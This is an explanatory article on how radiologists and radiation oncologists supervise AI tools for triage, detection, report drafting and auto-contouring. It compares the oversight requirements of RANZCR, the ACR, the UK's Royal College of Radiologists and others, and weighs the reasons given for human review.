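# Clinician supervision of autonomous and generative AI in radiology and radiation oncology

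## Which AI tools do radiologists and radiation oncologists use, and what is there to supervise?

Radiologists use images of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), to find, diagnose and monitor disease. Radiation oncologists treat cancer with high doses of radiation. In the United Kingdom they are called clinical oncologists and also prescribe drug treatments such as chemotherapy. Both specialties work on digital images, which suit artificial intelligence (AI) well. AI software now reorders radiologists' reading lists, marks and measures suspected tumours, and drafts reports. In radiotherapy it outlines tumours and organs, and in some departments it also helps to check the treatment plan.

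A specialist who supervises an AI tool needs to know what it produces and what happens to that output if nobody looks at it. Both depend on the stage of the patient's care at which the tool is used.

### From scan to signed report

A scan, such as a chest CT, starts with a request from another doctor. A radiographer (a technologist, in American usage) positions the patient and runs the scanner. AI may already be in use at this stage, since manufacturers often build it into the scanner to support image acquisition. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, a survey of every UK radiology department, 41% of departments reported such tools. The college, the UK professional body for radiologists and clinical oncologists, thinks the true share may be higher because staff can overlook software inside the scanner. This makes supervision difficult, since staff cannot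 monitor a tool they do not know they have.

The finished images join a worklist, the queue of scans radiologists read. A triage tool searches the list for urgent findings, such as bleeding inside the skull, a clot in the arteries of the lung (pulmonary embolism) or a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and moves those scans up. Regulators clear it to reorder the list, not to make the diagnosis. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, reports several measurements of the time saved. In one simulation, the average delay in reporting critical findings on chest X-rays fell from 11.2 to 2.7 days. The gain was smaller in real use on CT scans for pulmonary embolism, where the mean time to a report on positive scans fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. In another simulation, the average for pneumothorax fell from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest wait could grow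 unless the department added safeguards. Moving some scans up pushes others down, so a scan on which the tool misses bleeding may wait longer than it would have without the tool.

The radiologist then opens the scan. Detection tools mark suspicious areas on it, sometimes with a confidence score, and some serve as a second check for anything the radiologist missed. Measurement tools size a nodule or calculate a volume, while others retrieve the patient's earlier scans and show what has changed. Diagnostic tools grade the likelihood of disease. In a study by the Prostate Imaging–Cancer AI Consortium, which *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* summarises, 61 readers from 53 centres assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations. AI improved their accuracy but still left them a good deal to judge. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a measure of accuracy on which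 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.882 without AI and 0.916 with it. At a threshold of 3 on the five-point scale that radiologists use for these scans, specificity (the share of men without significant cancer whom the readers correctly cleared) rose from 46.7% to only 50.1%.

The last step is the report, which the referring doctor acts on. Radiologists have long dictated it, but AI tools can now draft it. Some import the findings of other AI tools into the department's report template, as HOPPR's Presto does, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Others use a vision–language model, which takes in the images and writes prose about them. Aidoc's First Read, for example, analyses chest X-rays and generates reports. In June 2026 it received a breakthrough designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which speeds up review but does not permit sale. The radiologist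 corrects the draft and signs it. Other software can then compare the radiologist's text with an image-detection tool's findings and raise an alert only where the two disagree.

### From planning scan to treatment

After an oncologist and a patient decide on radiotherapy, staff take a planning scan, usually a CT, with the patient in the treatment position. A professional then outlines the target volume (the region to treat) and the organs at risk (nearby normal organs whose dose must stay low) on the scan's slices. Leaving part of the tumour outside the outline can cause it to be underdosed, and outlining an organ inaccurately can expose it to unintended radiation.

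Auto-contouring software draws these outlines. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) describes two established methods. An atlas-based system holds 20 or more cases that clinicians have already outlined. It warps an old scan to match the new one and carries the old outlines across. A deep-learning system trains on many scans in which each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) is labelled as part of a named region, then labels the voxels of a new scan. Either way, the result depends on the earlier cases, so a system trained on adults may perform poorly on a child. The college wants the training scans to match the intended patients in age, sex, build, position and type of imaging, and in whether the patients have had surgery or have metal in their bodies that distorts the image.

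The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *Information for the public* says that in the NHS, a trained professional reviews the contours, and edits them if necessary, before anyone uses them to plan treatment. The reviewer is usually the clinical oncologist, but under local protocols it may be a therapeutic radiographer or a dosimetrist, a specialist in planning dose.

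Once the outlines are drawn, a dosimetrist or medical physicist builds the plan, choosing the angles, shapes and strengths of the beams to give the target its dose and spare the rest of the body. Planners judge a plan largely by the dose each outlined structure would receive. A wrong outline can therefore make a bad plan look good, which is why so much of the supervision in radiotherapy focuses on the outlines. Staff then check the plan, the oncologist approves it, and the patient returns for treatment, often daily for several weeks. Before each session, staff take images to line the patient up. If the anatomy has changed, because the tumour has shrunk or the bladder is fuller, they may redraw the outlines and recalculate the plan. In daily adaptive radiotherapy, they do this while the patient is on the treatment table, and the person who approves the new plan has only minutes to review it.

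AI has possible uses at each of these steps. Langmack and Lane (2024), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in radiotherapy*, an advice note for the UK's Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine, list automatic plan optimisation, automatic plan checking, image guidance and decisions in adaptive treatment, among others. In March 2024, when they wrote, little of this had moved beyond research and development, with contouring the main exception. Plan checking has since progressed somewhat. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025*, 35% of UK cancer centres had AI tools for quality assurance and plan checking, compared with 81% that had tools for contouring.

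### Generative and autonomous AI

People often confuse generative AI, which produces new text or images in response to an input, with autonomous AI, which completes a clinical task with limited or no human review of the individual case. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, whose remit covers both radiology and radiation oncology, defines the two terms separately and lists separate risks for each (RANZCR, 2024).

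A tool can be generative, autonomous, both or neither. A report drafter is generative, but it has little or no autonomy if a radiologist checks every draft against the images before signing. If its reports went out unsigned, it would also be autonomous. A tool that clears normal chest X-rays may produce only the label "normal", which is not generative, but the tool is autonomous if that label closes the case. Auto-contouring that a clinician reviews is neither generative nor autonomous in the ordinary sense of the words.

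Generative and autonomous tools therefore carry different hazards. A generative model can hallucinate, meaning that it writes a fluent sentence that nothing in the images or the record supports, but careful review may catch the error. An autonomous tool can make an error as ordinary as missing a fracture, and nobody is there to see it. The FDA's recent thinking also separates the two properties. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative devices, which sets no rules but outlines a possible framework for judging their risk on two axes. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies the axes as clinical significance and level of autonomy. Using autonomy as an axis implies that some generative devices are more autonomous than others.

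A newer term, agentic AI, refers to systems that plan and carry out a series of steps without a user starting each one. *Agentic AI in radiology* (2025), a commentary, gives reprioritising studies and automating administrative follow-up as examples, and says such systems are not yet widely used.

### How much of the output a person sees

With a human in the loop, a qualified person reviews each output before it affects a patient. Auto-contouring in the NHS works this way.

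A human on the loop watches the system's overall behaviour and can step in, but does not review every case. Worklist triage comes close to this. Nobody approves each change in the order of the queue, but a department can track how long scans wait and switch the tool off if the waits become unacceptable. A radiologist still reads every scan eventually, so diagnosis still has a human in the loop.

Under the last arrangement, no human reviews the case. For example, Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that a European certification of September 2026 allows breast-screening software from the company Vara to report normal examinations in 32 countries with no direct review by a radiologist. Blake's article is a brief news item, and the terms of the certificate would be stronger evidence. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the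 use of AI in healthcare* (2026) calls autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced".

Many other arrangements fall between these, as mammography shows. In standard double reading, two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers simulated a different scheme on more than 280,000 examinations, in which the AI's reading replaced the second radiologist's whenever it agreed with the first, and a second radiologist read only the cases where they differed. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, this removed up to 87% of second readings while maintaining screening performance. Other researchers, working in routine practice, kept both radiologists and ran the AI afterwards. If it flagged a mammogram that both had cleared, an arbitrator reviewed it, and the programme found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. The same kind of software could be used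 in either scheme, reducing human readings in one and adding them in the other. Autonomy therefore depends at least as much on the workflow as on the product, and a department can change it without changing the software.

### Colleges, medical boards and device regulators

Three kinds of body have authority over this work, each with a different role. Professional colleges, such as the Royal College of Radiologists, RANZCR and the American College of Radiology, set standards for specialists, including for the use of AI, but do not license doctors or approve products.

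Medical boards decide who may practise medicine and discipline doctors who fail to meet professional standards. In the UK, the General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors and grants licences to practise. In the United States, each state has its own arrangements. Boards have authority over doctors, regardless of what software those doctors use.

Device regulators decide what a company may sell and for what intended use, meaning the task, patients and setting in the instructions for use. The regulator is the FDA in the United States and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the UK. Not all software counts as a device, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether theirs does. A product can also become a device after a hospital has bought it. The Royal College of Radiologists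 gives the example of ambient scribes, programs that transcribe a consultation. Many need no MHRA approval as long as they only transcribe, but some have added generative summaries and now need it, so a hospital can end up using an unapproved device without having changed anything itself.

Suppose a radiologist starts treating the absence of a flag from a triage tool as proof that a head scan is normal, and stops looking closely at unflagged scans. The regulator cleared the tool to reorder a list of scans, so this use falls outside the clearance. College standards describe what a careful specialist would have done, and the board decides whether the radiologist keeps their licence.

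### How widely departments use these tools

The UK has the most complete figures because the Royal College of Radiologists surveys the head of every radiology department and cancer centre, and all of them responded. The college began collecting data for the latest census in September 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The table shows the share of departments or centres with each tool and, among those using it, the share that reported a lighter or heavier workload.

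| Tool | In use | Lighter workload | Heavier workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology: image interpretation | 58% | 13% | 15% |
| Radiology: image acquisition | 41% | 16% | 32% |
| Radiology: prioritisation (triage) | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Radiology: report drafting | 11% | 24% | 0% |
| Oncology: contouring | 81% | 76% | 0% |
| Oncology: plan checking | 35% | 22% | 0% |

Contouring stands out because AI saves an oncologist the time of drawing an outline, even though the oncologist still has to check it. A radiologist has to read the scan anyway, so the AI's marks are one more thing to look at. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI slowed down acute stroke reporting because radiologists had to check its output, which was often wrong, and then explain it in the report.

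In the UK, 75% of radiology departments and 81% of cancer centres now use AI for at least one purpose, compared with 69% and 63% in 2024 (Royal College of Radiologists, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*). The rise among cancer centres is probably smaller than it looks. The 81% covers any centre using AI, but a Royal College of Radiologists briefing on auto-contouring (2025) described the 63% as centres that had deployed AI tools within the past year. It may be fairer to compare the 63% with the 66% of centres in the 2025 census that had implemented some form of AI that year.

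The available US figures count products rather than hospitals. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports an analysis by Pouyan Golshani and colleagues, who found that the FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 (76.5%) of the 1,430 AI devices on the agency's public list through the end of 2025. The latest count for radiology alone, from the vendor RT Medical, is 1,164 of 1,524 devices through March 2026. Another company, IntuitionLabs, counts 1,614 entries on the whole list after the 4 September update, which would mean roughly 1,230 in radiology if its share has held. Totals vary slightly between trackers, and the list is incomplete. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA compiles it from product codes and device summaries, and sometimes adds older devices.

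All but 54 of the 1,430 devices reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That process seldom involves testing whether patients do better. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for every AI device on the market by early December 2025, in all specialties. He could link 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, and found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

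## What do the professional colleges require of a specialist who uses AI?

The professional colleges all want a qualified person to take responsibility for the output of an AI tool. They differ in how much detail they give, whether they address the individual doctor or the whole department, and whether they write "must" or "should". RANZCR, the Australian and New Zealand college, has issued guidance on AI for both radiologists and radiation oncologists. The American College of Radiology (ACR) approved detailed recommendations in 2026, but these cover only imaging.

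### RANZCR's four duties

RANZCR published two position papers in August 2024, one on autonomous AI and one on generative AI. The notice announcing them gives the main point in its title, *AI used for treatment must have doctor oversight, says College* (2024). RANZCR's *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) advocates a human in the loop. The college's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) stresses that users need to understand a tool's risks and requirements before they use it in a clinic.

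The college's summary of the two papers sets out four practices for members using either kind of AI. The first is due diligence, which means that before adopting a tool, members should check that it is clinically validated and complies with local regulations. The summary gives no threshold for "validated", so buyers must largely decide for themselves what evidence is enough. Lunde found so few devices with evidence on patient outcomes that a department requiring such evidence would have very few to choose from.

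Members should also protect privacy by keeping sensitive patient information out of publicly available AI tools. This duty can conflict with using generative AI to put medical language into plain words for patients, which RANZCR lists as a benefit. For example, a radiologist who pastes an identifiable report into a public chatbot to get a plain-language version has breached the duty.

The remaining duties apply for as long as the tool is in use. Members should monitor it continuously to see that it stays safe and effective, and should always involve qualified healthcare professionals in interpreting and using its output. "Involve" could mean anything from glancing at a draft report to comparing every sentence with the images. The paper on autonomous AI narrows the meaning, since a human in the loop has to review every case. AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight* quotes John Slavotinek,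 RANZCR's president when the papers came out, asking members to "closely supervise AI" in clinical settings.

RANZCR says in its summary that professionals must stay involved in decisions "no matter how advanced the AI". A developer therefore could not avoid this requirement by showing that its software makes fewer mistakes than a radiologist. The college also wants the outputs of autonomous systems to be understandable both at the time of use and afterwards, so that someone can work out why a patient received a particular result.

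### The detailed rules for radiology

RANZCR had already written much more specific rules for radiologists in chapter 9 of its *Standards of Practice for Clinical Radiology* (version 11.2). That version dates from July 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. In September 2025 the college's *Artificial Intelligence* web page still directed radiologists to chapter 9.

Most of the chapter concerns the "Practice", meaning the hospital department, private clinic or community service that provides radiology. Each standard has indicators that describe what the practice would need to show to prove it complies. Nine ethical principles precede the standards, and some apply directly to the doctor. The doctor must be able to interpret the basis on which the AI reached a result, consider whether it may be biased, and exercise clinical judgement about the findings. The doctor and patient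 then decide on care together. RANZCR places responsibility for the decision mainly on the doctor but accepts that the hospital and the manufacturer may share it.

RANZCR requires a practice to put a named radiologist, the Chief Radiologist Information Officer, in charge of its AI. The job need not be full-time, and a small practice can give the duties to one of its radiologists. The officer oversees how tools are chosen, introduced and monitored, and how staff are trained. They must also consult the radiographers, physicists, nurses and others whose work a tool will change. In 2020, the college left the officer and the radiology team to decide how much autonomy a tool has in their department. A department that follows the college's 2024 paper has less choice, because it will keep a human in the loop.

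Before buying a tool, the practice must ask its developer some awkward questions:

- Did the developer use separate sets of data to train, validate and test the tool?
- Who labelled the training images, and how did they establish the right answer for each one?
- Which patients did the images come from, and do they resemble the practice's own patients in age, sex, ethnicity and clinical risk?
- On which makes of scanner, and with which settings, did the developer test it?

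Staff must not use a tool that is still in development to guide a patient's care. A tool also must not keep learning once it is in clinical use. The developer can train a parallel copy, but the practice cannot use that copy on patients until someone has tested it, and the regulator must authorise any substantial change to the model. For each patient, the practice must record which software and version it used, so that if a version later proves faulty, the practice can find the patients whose scans that version analysed.

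These rules suit the software of 2020, which typically did one task with a fixed model. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. If a supplier changed a chatbot's model without notice, a hospital could hardly keep an accurate record of versions, let alone test each one before using it.

The requirement to understand how a tool reaches its conclusions is hard to meet even for older software. RANZCR wants the medical team to be able to understand and explain how the tool generally works, how it arrived at a conclusion, and how confident it was. A deep-learning system calculates its conclusion using millions of numerical weights, and no radiologist can follow that calculation as they could follow a colleague's reasoning. The college acknowledges that AI results can be hard to interpret. On a strict reading, the rule would exclude many detection tools now in use. A department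 could more easily meet a looser reading, in which the radiologist knows what kind of tool it is, which area of the image it marked and how often it is wrong.

Radiation oncologists have no equivalent of chapter 9. RANZCR has drafted a separate module of AI standards for them, which was still out for consultation in September 2025. The ethical principles apply to AI throughout medicine, so they cover radiotherapy, as do the four duties of 2024. Neither sets out which records a radiation oncologist should keep or who should be in charge of a department's contouring software. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists deals with contouring in its separate 2024 guidance.

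### The qualified end-user in the United States

The ACR wrote its rules, the ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence, with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), which specialises in computing for medical imaging. The ACR took comments on a draft until 26 September 2025, and its Council approved the parameter in early May 2026. SIIM (2026) calls it the industry's first comprehensive "operating manual" for using AI in clinical work, though RANZCR's chapter had covered much of the same material six years earlier. Practice parameters normally take effect on 1 October of the year the Council approves them. The text on the ACR's standards website has no adoption date, so its wording may differ in places from what the Council approved.

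The parameter applies to everyone who deploys imaging AI or acts on its output, including technologists, physicists and administrators as well as doctors. It covers software that detects, triages, diagnoses or measures, including generative tools that the FDA does not currently regulate. It excludes radiotherapy planning and AI that works inside the scanner, for example to speed up an MRI. Although the ACR's members include radiation oncologists, the parameter gives them no rules for checking an AI-drawn outline.

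Much of the parameter depends on the definition of a qualified end-user, a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI and has trained on the particular tool well enough to judge whether its output is valid. Under this definition, a doctor who cannot read a chest CT alone does not become qualified because a program marks the nodules, and an expert radiologist is not qualified to use a tool they have never learned. It matters whether the approved text says "practitioner" or the narrower "physician", because nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States also hold licences.

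The ACR then lists what a qualified end-user should understand about a tool:

- what input the tool needs, and which data it uses to produce its result
- what the FDA cleared it to do, if the FDA has cleared it
- what its output means and how to interpret it
- how image quality, the scanning protocol and the make of scanner may affect it
- how it may perform for patients of different ages, sexes, races and ethnicities
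- how the frequency of the disease affects its performance

The last item is easy to overlook, and a hypothetical example shows why it matters. Suppose a tool flags 90% of head scans that show bleeding and 10% of those that do not. In an emergency department where 100 of every 1,000 scans show bleeding, it flags 90 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 scans without bleeding, so half of its flags are right. In an outpatient clinic where only 10 of every 1,000 scans show bleeding, the same tool flags 9 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 scans without bleeding, so only one flag in twelve is right. A radiologist who moved from the emergency department to the clinic and trusted the flags as much as before would trust them far too much.

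The ACR asks for less explanation than RANZCR, which demands one for each conclusion. The ACR wants users to clearly understand how a model works, but it only encourages manufacturers to provide confidence scores and show which images the model used. A department can meet that standard with tools now on the market.

The ACR is less absolute than RANZCR about the review of individual cases. It recommends that only qualified end-users who can accurately assess a tool's output use the tool. It also recommends against sending AI output to others, or storing it permanently, unless a qualified end-user has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. But it also asks practices to consider whether their tools release output straight into the patient's record or only after review. Direct release would go against the ACR's advice, but the ACR does not prohibit it outright.

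The ACR similarly says that nobody should use triage software to make a diagnosis unless the practice has made "an informed decision to use it 'off-label'". The radiologist who slips into treating unflagged head scans as normal has made no such decision. A practice that studied the evidence and agreed to the change might satisfy the ACR, but it would still be using the software for a purpose the FDA had not cleared.

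### The governance group

RANZCR puts one radiologist in charge, but the ACR recommends that each practice have an AI governance group to oversee a tool from selection and testing to monitoring and, eventually, withdrawal. The group should include a radiologist and other staff who work with the tool, such as physicists, computing staff, administrators and lawyers.

The ACR wants the group to be impartial, so the clinician who asks for a tool should not take part in deciding on it, and a developer should not attend discussions of its own product. These precautions are sensible, since someone enthusiastic about a tool may be slow to notice its faults. They may be hard to follow in a practice with only a few radiologists, where the person who wants the tool may also be the only one who understands it. RANZCR's arrangement is easier for a small practice to set up, but it leaves more to one person's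 judgement.

The group should meet regularly and keep notes. The practice should also keep an inventory of every AI model in use, with its version, intended purpose, introduction date and test results, and a log of who has trained on it. A radiologist should be able to check there, for example, whether a tool is suitable for children.

Local acceptance testing comes before general use. Local experts agree on what counts as good enough, so that they don't lower the standard after a disappointing result, and then try the tool on the practice's own data. They can test it on a system cut off from patient care, or introduce it to a few trained users first. After that, the practice should track the tool's performance. In its announcement of the approved parameter, the ACR adds that practices should define stop rules, which set out in advance when to switch a tool off.

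### Generative tools that no regulator has cleared

An FDA-cleared device comes with instructions for use, which state its purpose and how it performed in testing. A language model a hospital has set up to summarise reports may have neither clearance nor instructions. The ACR therefore recommends additional oversight for tools outside FDA regulation, including generative AI and models a practice has built itself. The practice may need to send the tool to its institutional review board, which normally protects people who take part in research. The practice may also need more resources for monitoring and an extra review by its lawyers and privacy staff.

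The reasoning is sound, since the practice has to do the checking that a regulator would otherwise have done. But the least tested tools then require the most local expertise, and the ACR does not say how much extra oversight is enough, so "additional" could mean one more meeting or several months of testing.

The ACR is even more cautious about foundation models for imaging, which are large general-purpose models that can describe a whole scan instead of answering one question about it. The ACR states that, at the time of writing, the FDA did not regulate such models for patient care and no company marketed them for that use in the United States. It warns that their performance may drift or be unpredictable, that clinical validation is limited, and that liability for malpractice is unclear. Aidoc's breakthrough designation and the FDA's discussion paper on generative devices suggest that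 this position may change before the parameter is next revised.

### The United Kingdom, Europe, Canada and Ghana

In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) also wants radiologists to keep control of the report. Its consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, says that radiologists will continue to issue the "human actionable report" after AI arrives. This is a report written for the particular patient, with a tentative diagnosis and other possible explanations. On this view, an algorithm that looks only for bleeding in the images would not produce a report even if it were perfectly accurate, because the radiologist also considers symptoms, blood tests, earlier scans and tissue samples.

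Apart from an objection to autonomous AI, the January 2026 position of the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) consists mostly of requests to government. One request is for a national deliberation on medical liability where clinicians have used AI, which the RCR wants to involve industry, regulators, hospitals, clinicians and patients. The RCR's page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* also lists practical help for members, including templates for auditing AI tools and a registry that shows which tools other UK departments use.

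The European Society of Radiology and the Canadian Association of Radiologists issued a joint statement with RANZCR, the ACR and the Radiological Society of North America (Brady et al., 2024), which five publishers printed in almost identical form. According to Imaging Technology News (2024), the statement covers what developers, regulators and buyers should consider before a tool enters clinical practice, and suggests how to monitor its stability and safety afterwards and how to assess whether it might be suitable to work autonomously.

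That last part fits awkwardly with RANZCR's later position. In January 2024 the college signed a joint statement that treats autonomy as something to assess tool by tool. By September it was telling members that humans must stay involved "no matter how advanced" the AI becomes. The two can be reconciled if the joint statement describes what might become acceptable one day and the RANZCR papers describe what is acceptable now, but the September wording is hard to read as a temporary rule.

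The Ghana Association of Radiologists was blunter, warning diagnostic centres at its 2026 annual meeting against issuing AI-generated reports without a licensed doctor's authorisation. News Ghana reports that it told centres relying on unsupervised AI reports to stop immediately or risk legal and regulatory consequences. Most of the other colleges' guidance is for specialists and departments that already want to supervise AI properly, whereas the Ghanaian statement concerns businesses that may have no radiologist at all. A rule about how a radiologist should check a draft would be of little use to those businesses.

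| Document | Scope | Review of individual cases | Monitoring | "Must" or "should"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANZCR standards, chapter 9 (July 2020) | Radiology | Doctor exercises clinical judgement; lead radiologist and team set each tool's autonomy | Lead radiologist oversees it | Must |
| Brady and colleagues, joint statement (January 2024) | Radiology | Ways to assess whether a tool could work autonomously | Ways to check stability and safety | Suggests |
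| RANZCR position papers (August 2024) | Radiology and radiation oncology | Human in the loop; qualified professionals always involved | Continuous | Recommends, with "must" for human involvement |
| Royal College of Radiologists, position (January 2026) and reporting draft | AI in healthcare; radiology reports | Radiologist issues the report; autonomous AI not currently permissible | Audit templates for members | "Will", in the reporting draft |
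| ACR-SIIM parameter (approved May 2026) | Imaging, including generative tools | Only qualified end-users use AI; output goes through normal reporting | Ongoing, with stop rules | Should |
| Ghana Association of Radiologists (2026), as reported by News Ghana | Radiology reports | Licensed doctor authorises every AI report | Wants stronger oversight by the authorities | Must |

### What force these documents have

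None of these documents is a law, and writing "must" in one does not give a college the power to punish anyone. They matter legally mainly in negligence cases, where a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning the care that a reasonably competent specialist would have given. A college's published advice is an obvious place to look for what that care involves.

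In the preamble to its parameters, the ACR calls them an educational tool, says that it does not intend them to set a legal standard of care, and cautions against using them in litigation. A doctor may responsibly depart from the guidance if the patient's condition, the available resources or newer knowledge justify it. The ACR suggests that a doctor who departs substantially consider recording the reasons in the patient's notes.

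A footnote to the same preamble cites two cases that show courts may not always follow it. Both concern earlier ACR standards or professional guidelines in general. In 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat an ACR standard on fluoroscopy (live X-ray imaging) as a national rule on who may perform the procedure, relying on the ACR's own statement of the standard's purpose. In *Stanley v. McCarver*, a 2003 Arizona appeal case, a concurring judge considered published guidelines "useful in determining the duty owed or the standard of care", even though ACR standards do not themselves establish it.

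The Arizona opinion carries limited weight because it is a concurring opinion, which gives a judge's separate reasons for agreeing with the result and does not bind other courts. But the two cases are compatible, since a court can refuse to treat a parameter as the standard of care and still let an expert witness rely on it as evidence of what careful radiologists do. The disclaimer therefore offers a radiologist some protection, though not much if they ignored the advice and cannot explain why. RANZCR's "must" would presumably make an expert's argument easier, because a mandatory rule is harder to describe as one reasonable option among several.

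Accreditation could give the recommendations in the ACR's parameter more force, because a practice that wanted it would have to show an outside body that it had followed them. Practices can already apply to become an ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI, a voluntary scheme with many of the same requirements, including a governance group, an inventory and local testing. The ACR is now developing a formal accreditation programme for imaging AI. In AuntMinnie's *SIIM: Quality management needed for successful use of imaging AI*, Tessa Cook, who chaired the parameter's writing committee, said that plenty of work remained. A 2025 paper that she cited gave spring 2027 as the expected date for the Council to approve the programme.

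Legislators can turn professional advice into law. The ACR notes that some US states may already require radiologists to report the AI's output, and Pennsylvania's House of Representatives has passed a bill on AI in healthcare that emphasises physician oversight. In Ghana, the radiologists' association has asked the authorities to strengthen enforcement, because it cannot close a diagnostic centre itself.

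## Why do the colleges treat supervision as essential?

The colleges give several reasons for supervising AI, usually in a sentence or two each. Most depend on the fact that the tools make mistakes, so they become weaker as the tools improve. This matters most for RANZCR, which wants humans to stay involved however advanced the AI becomes and so needs a reason that would still hold for a much better tool.

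### The cost of one mistake

RANZCR points out that even a small error by an autonomous system can have serious consequences in cancer diagnosis or treatment. A missed tumour may grow until the next scan, and a wrong outline can affect every session of a course of radiotherapy. In a press release reprinted in Oncology News Australia's *RANZCR*, the college adds that close oversight is vital because doctors now use AI for increasingly complex tasks, including planning tumour treatment.

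The stakes are high, but a doctor's error can be as grave as an AI's. High stakes justify a review only if the reviewer catches enough of the AI's errors. High stakes also don't justify the same precautions for every tool. The Royal College of Radiologists asks for stronger evidence the more autonomous the task is or the more it could affect the patient. If a tool made grave errors less often than a specialist, the severity of those errors would be a reason to favour the tool.

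### New hospitals, scanners and patients

An AI tool learns from scans from particular hospitals and machines, and may do worse on scans from others. The Royal College of Radiologists thinks many tools would need further training on local data.

The size of the fall varies a good deal. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) covers six studies that compare AI models' accuracy on data like their training data with their accuracy on data from elsewhere. In one, Giganti and colleagues (2025) tested commercial software that looks for significant cancer on prostate MRI. The area under the curve fell from 0.95 to 0.91, but sensitivity (the share of cancers the software found) fell only from 96% to 95%, and specificity from 68% to 67%. In another, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified bone metastases on whole-body CT, and accuracy fell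 from 92.3% to 91.1%. The review is small and contains at least one mistake, as its table lists prostate cancer as the diagnosis in a study of scans of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose.

Some failures are much larger. *Using Artificial Intelligence as a Risk Prediction Model* (2025), a review of AI for uncertain prostate MRI findings, says that models developed at a single hospital often perform markedly worse at others. Bertelli and colleagues, for example, trained models on data that followed version 2.0 of the radiologists' five-point scale. On data that followed version 2.1, accuracy fell towards the level of guessing, though the two sets of patients may have differed in other ways. The review also describes more encouraging work, in which researchers at several centres standardised their methods and recalibrated the model on outside data.

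Reviewing each case is only a partial remedy. In a chest CT study from the systematic review, sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4% at a new site, which means four or five more missed cases for every 100 patients with disease. A radiologist reading one scan at a time would hardly notice the drop. Local acceptance testing and monitoring are better at detecting it because they measure errors across many patients. Case review is more useful for unusual cases, where a specialist can see that a patient has a metal implant or anatomy altered by surgery and distrust the output for that reason.

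### Differences between groups of patients

A tool can be accurate on average and still work badly for one group. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, the colleges' 2024 joint statement, includes justice, or fairness, among the four principles of medical ethics that apply to AI. Earlier software for chest X-rays systematically underdiagnosed Black patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) notes that such errors could lead to wrong triage decisions and delayed treatment.

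Language models can show differences of this kind even when the disease is the same. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 diagnostic puzzles from a published series. Each puzzle had eight versions, each with a different combination of patient race and sex. The study compared three prompting methods across 123,552 responses. A basic prompt produced ten significant differences in accuracy related to race or sex. Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, produced four. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in steps before it answers, produced none.

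The evidence that one group fared worst is weak. Black patients had four of the ten instances of significantly lower accuracy, and an even split among the four racial and ethnic groups would have given each group two or three. A finding of "no significant differences" also doesn't prove that no difference remained. The finding more useful to a hospital is that overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three methods, so a department that tracked only average accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the fairest method.

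A radiologist reviewing a draft sees only one patient, so they cannot tell whether the model would have answered differently for someone else. Detecting a gap between groups requires statistics for each group. Better tools would narrow the gap only if every group benefited. Specialists can be biased too, so it is fair to compare the model with their record across the same groups rather than with perfection.

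### Output that nobody can explain

The American College of Radiology's blog post *What Radiology Can Learn* says that AI tools must be explainable and verifiable, and that doctors should use them under clinical oversight. No one can follow a deep-learning system's calculation, so a specialist has to judge the result by comparing it with the images and with what is known about the patient.

Explanations supplied by the software are a poor substitute for supervision. A common type, the saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a study of chest X-rays in which some of these maps scored between 0.024 and 0.16 for locating the disease, on a measure where 1 is perfect. In a randomised experiment also cited in the review, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by roughly 9 to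 11 percentage points, and showing the clinicians an explanation did not restore it.

Doctors use some treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts. Good trials can justify using a treatment without an explanation, so the argument would weaken if more AI tools had them, though Lunde's count suggests that few do. Radiologists also cannot judge every output without knowing how the tool reached it. If a tool predicts a patient's ten-year risk of cancer from a scan that looks normal, the radiologist has nothing in the image to check the prediction against.

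### Two readers with different weaknesses

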